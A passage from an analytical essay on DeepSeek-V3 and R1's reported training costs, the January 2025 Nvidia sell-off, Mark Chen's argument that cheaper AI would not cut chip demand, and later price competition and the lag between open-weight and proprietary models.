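An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision DeepSeek mostly used. At that speed, 2.664 million GPU-hours would allow over four times as many operations as V3 needed, so the chips worked at about 23% of their theoretical maximum. Epoch AI considers that rate unspectacular, and it would be even lower if DeepSeek had concealed some GPU-hours. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and was instead puzzled that the run had cost so much.

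*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly a tenth below the reported total.

Both checks rely on DeepSeek's reported token count. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, but as Amodei notes, outsiders can't confirm how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. If DeepSeek had used three times the data and three times the hours but reported only a third of each, the numbers would fit just as well. I see no sign of this, and 14.8 trillion tokens is a normal amount for a model of that period.

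The reported hours also look reasonable compared with those for other companies' final runs. The Llama figure in this table comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and the Apertus and gpt-oss figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

| Model | Developer | GPU-hours | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 30.84 million | H100 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | about 6 million | H200 |
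| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2.788 million | H800 |
| gpt-oss 120B | OpenAI | 2.1 million | H100 |

Llama took 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3 and performed about as well or worse. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. V3's mixture-of-experts design could therefore account for most of the saving. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* lists other techniques that helped, such as doing some arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and writing custom software to make up for the H800's slower connections between chips.

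OpenAI's gpt-oss took fewer GPU-hours to train than V3. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and so could draw on several more months of progress, but DeepSeek was clearly not the only company that could manage a final run of this size.

The closest match for R1's reasoning stage is MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning took about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours and cost $530,000. R1's $294,000 is a little over half of that.

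## Was the reaction to DeepSeek's costs overblown?

The largest reaction to DeepSeek was on the stock market. On Monday, January 27, 2025, the day before Chen's thread, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, which a CNBC story on NBC DFW called the biggest drop ever for a US company. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, whose data centre businesses rely on Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7%. Fortune (2025) reported that the chipmaker TSMC lost more than 15% and its supplier ASML nearly 8%. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 3% and lost nearly all its gains for the year, according to Fox Business' *China's DeepSeek derails Nasdaq, Nvidia, AI darlings*.

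The usual explanation was that if DeepSeek could build a model close to o1 for a few million dollars, AI companies would need far fewer chips and data centres than they had planned. One of those plans was Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project announced only days earlier, with Oracle as one of its main investors.

Investors may have had other reasons to sell. That week, the OpenAI employee roon suggested they might expect tighter US limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, or think that a free model this good would make it harder for American labs to pay for chips. The only explanation that made no sense to roon was that investors expected the world to want less computing.

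### Chen's argument

Chen directed his argument at that last explanation. He accepted that combining pre-training with reasoning had made a given level of ability cheaper.

But developers may not keep the saving. Suppose reaching o1's level of ability used to cost $100 million and now costs $10 million. A company satisfied with that level saves $90 million, while one that expects customers to pay for something better can still spend the full $100 million and get a more capable model. Investors who expected chip sales to fall were assuming that most companies would take the saving, but Chen wrote that OpenAI would do the opposite.

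He also argued that a company can be good at serving models cheaply without being able to build better ones. Distillation is the clearest example. A large model might solve 80 out of 100 hard problems at $1 each. Its developer could have it write solutions to many thousands of similar problems, then train a small model on those solutions. If the small model solves 75 of the 100 at 5 cents each, that is a twentyfold saving, but the best available model still solves only 80. Solving 90 would require a better model, which distilling the old one again wouldn't produce.

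This is a fair account of distillation, but it doesn't explain much of R1's own low price. R1 is a full-sized model, and DeepSeek made it cheap to run largely through the design of its base model. One example is the cache, where a model stores the results of processing earlier text so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for each new word. TMTPost's *推理成本砍掉一半以上，OpenAI摸着DeepSeek过河* (roughly, "OpenAI cuts serving costs by more than half, following DeepSeek across the river") reports that DeepSeek shrank this cache by 93.3% in an earlier model, V2, compared with its predecessor. The same memory could then hold about 15 times as much cached text. DeepSeek kept the technique for V3, the base model for R1.

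### Did cheaper AI reduce the demand for chips?

Two of Chen's colleagues at OpenAI agreed with him. Noam Brown had said that better algorithms and more computing power complement each other. Stephen McAleer wrote that R1 showed how well a reasoning model could do with a small amount of computing power, and added, "Now imagine what you can do with a large amount of compute."

All three had an interest in defending OpenAI's spending, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself. But some people outside OpenAI made the same argument. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, made it in reply to the journalist Karen Hao, who had written that DeepSeek showed relentless scaling was far from the best way to develop AI. Goldberg said that DeepSeek's base model was among the largest in existence and had been trained on a huge amount of text. In his view, DeepSeek had simply scaled more efficiently.

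Many people also brought up the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that as steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal, because people found more uses for them. The same could happen with AI, but if each answer needs a tenth of the computing, total demand for computing rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers.

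So far, demand seems to have grown fast enough. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) cites data from Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many models. By October 2026, these customers' average cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level, yet their total spending had risen. They must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens (1/0.433 ≈ 2.3). The data cover only one company's traffic, and some of the growth may come from new customers.

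According to TMTPost, when the cache takes up less memory, developers use the space for longer documents, more users at once, and agents that take 50 or 100 steps on a task instead of 10. Each request may need less memory, but the total stays the same or grows.

OpenAI's spending also fits Chen's prediction. According to leaked accounts cited by TMTPost, OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, including more than $17.2 billion paid to Microsoft for cloud computing. In January 2026, OpenAI signed a contract worth over $10 billion with the chip company Cerebras. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) still described demand for OpenAI's models as "growing faster than capacity". Beyond OpenAI, TMTPost reports that SK Hynix and Samsung had sold their whole year's output of the newest AI memory in advance, for use with Nvidia's latest chips.

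So the forecast that cheap models would soon reduce the need for chips was wrong, at least for these two years. It's less clear that this spending was wise. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion and its operating loss was $20.9 billion, so it was buying much more computing than its customers were paying for.

Nvidia's share price has since recovered, as The Deep View's *LLMs won't get us to AGI* mentions. But a share price reflects what might happen as well as what is most likely, so the recovery doesn't show that the investors who sold in January were foolish. Suppose they saw a one-in-three chance that cheap models would halve Nvidia's value, and otherwise expected no change. The shares should then have fallen by about 17%, which is what they did. Those odds could have been right even if the bad outcome never came. I don't know what odds investors had in mind, though. A fall of that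 size within a day, a month after DeepSeek had published V3's cost, looks more like alarm than calculation.

### Are cost and capability really separate?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted Chen's claim that work on cost and work on capability were "increasingly decoupled". A reasoning model gives better answers when it can think for longer or make more attempts, so a company that makes thinking cheaper can afford to give users better answers.

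OpenAI's o1 illustrates this. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 74% with one attempt per problem to 93% with 1,000. Hardly anyone would pay for 1,000 attempts at a maths problem, but if serving became 1,000 times cheaper, users could get the 93% score for roughly what the 74% score used to cost, without any change to the model.

Cheap serving also lowers the cost of training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate a huge number of answers. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million (650 rounds of 8,192). A developer that can generate text at half the cost can run far more of this training on the same budget.

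Mowshowitz did accept that paying for more thinking, teaching a model to use a longer chain of thought, and making the model itself smarter are still different things. Chen's narrower claim, that cheap serving "doesn't imply" better capabilities, therefore still holds. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna cost a hundredth as much per token as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, described Luna as less powerful.

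The word "decoupled" has held up less well, partly because of OpenAI's own work. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote much of the low-level software that runs it, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments that made it over 15% more efficient at generating text. OpenAI expects such savings to come faster as its models improve. A more capable model can therefore lower serving costs, and the savings can fund more training.

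### Did R1 threaten OpenAI's business?

Even if Chen was right about chips, a rival that gives away a similar model is a problem for a company that sells one. Chen's thread barely touched on this, but within days Altman said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a new strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download.

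By 2026 the pressure on prices was easy to see. This table compares the prices Woolf lists for OpenAI's smallest models and DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash.

| Model | Date of price | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 26, 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 30, 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
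| GPT-6 Luna | September 22, 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

In June, OpenAI charged about 21 times as much as DeepSeek for output text. Three months later it charged less than twice as much, and its price for input text was lower than DeepSeek's April price.

OpenAI attributes these cuts to efficiency, and some of the savings are clearly real. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* relays a June 2026 report by The Information that OpenAI's engineers had cut the cost of serving ChatGPT visitors without an account by more than half. It was unclear whether their method would work as well for the full product. According to TMTPost, OpenAI and Broadcom also unveiled a chip called Jalapeño that month, which could reportedly halve serving costs too.

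But an 80% price cut is hard to explain by efficiency alone. TMTPost reports that OpenAI's sales of access to developers had a gross margin of 39% in early 2026, so $1 of sales cost about 61 cents to provide. If Luna had that margin, OpenAI would have had to cut Luna's costs by about two-thirds just to break even at the new price. Luna's margin may well have been higher, in which case OpenAI could have given up some profit instead.

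Competition is the most likely reason OpenAI cut its prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost if OpenAI hadn't cut Luna's price. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other, so DeepSeek wasn't the only source of pressure.

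### How far behind are open models now?

OpenAI can charge more than DeepSeek only while it has something better to sell. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured proprietary models' lead over open-weight ones in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first public proprietary model that had matched or beaten its score on an index of several tests, and counted the days between the two releases.

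R1 was 130 days behind when it came out on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had previewed o1 130 days earlier, on September 12, 2024. So on this index, R1 had caught up with the preview but not with the full o1 released in December, which fits R1's weaker results outside mathematics.

On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, and the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

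Other measurements give a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. If that difference still holds, Raschka's figures may make open models look closer than they are. He also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

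Almost two years after R1, the labs that spend the most on computing are still ahead, as Chen expected, but only by three or four months. A customer who doesn't need the best model can wait and then pay much less, which limits what OpenAI can earn from each new model.

### What has Chen said since?

Chen has continued to defend heavy spending on computing, though he doesn't seem to have publicly revisited his judgement of DeepSeek. In Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a December interview, he was talking about rivals in general when he said OpenAI was "not in the business of replicating the results of other labs".

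He also said OpenAI uses more computing power to explore new ideas than to train the models it releases. This is a better answer to the excitement over the $5.6 million figure than anything in his thread. If most of the computing power goes into finding what works, a cheap final run saves only a small part of the bill, and a company that wants to find the next method first still needs a lot of chips.

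Chen is hardly neutral about this, since he and Pachocki regularly rank about 300 research projects to decide which ones get computing power. He joked that colleagues try to make "backroom deals" for it. But OpenAI has acted on what he wrote about pushing both axes. In the same interview, Chen said the company had spent the previous six months strengthening its pre-training, the older of the two. In June 2026, he said on the podcast Let Them Cook that he "fairly strongly disagrees" that pre-training is dead, according to CEOInterviews.
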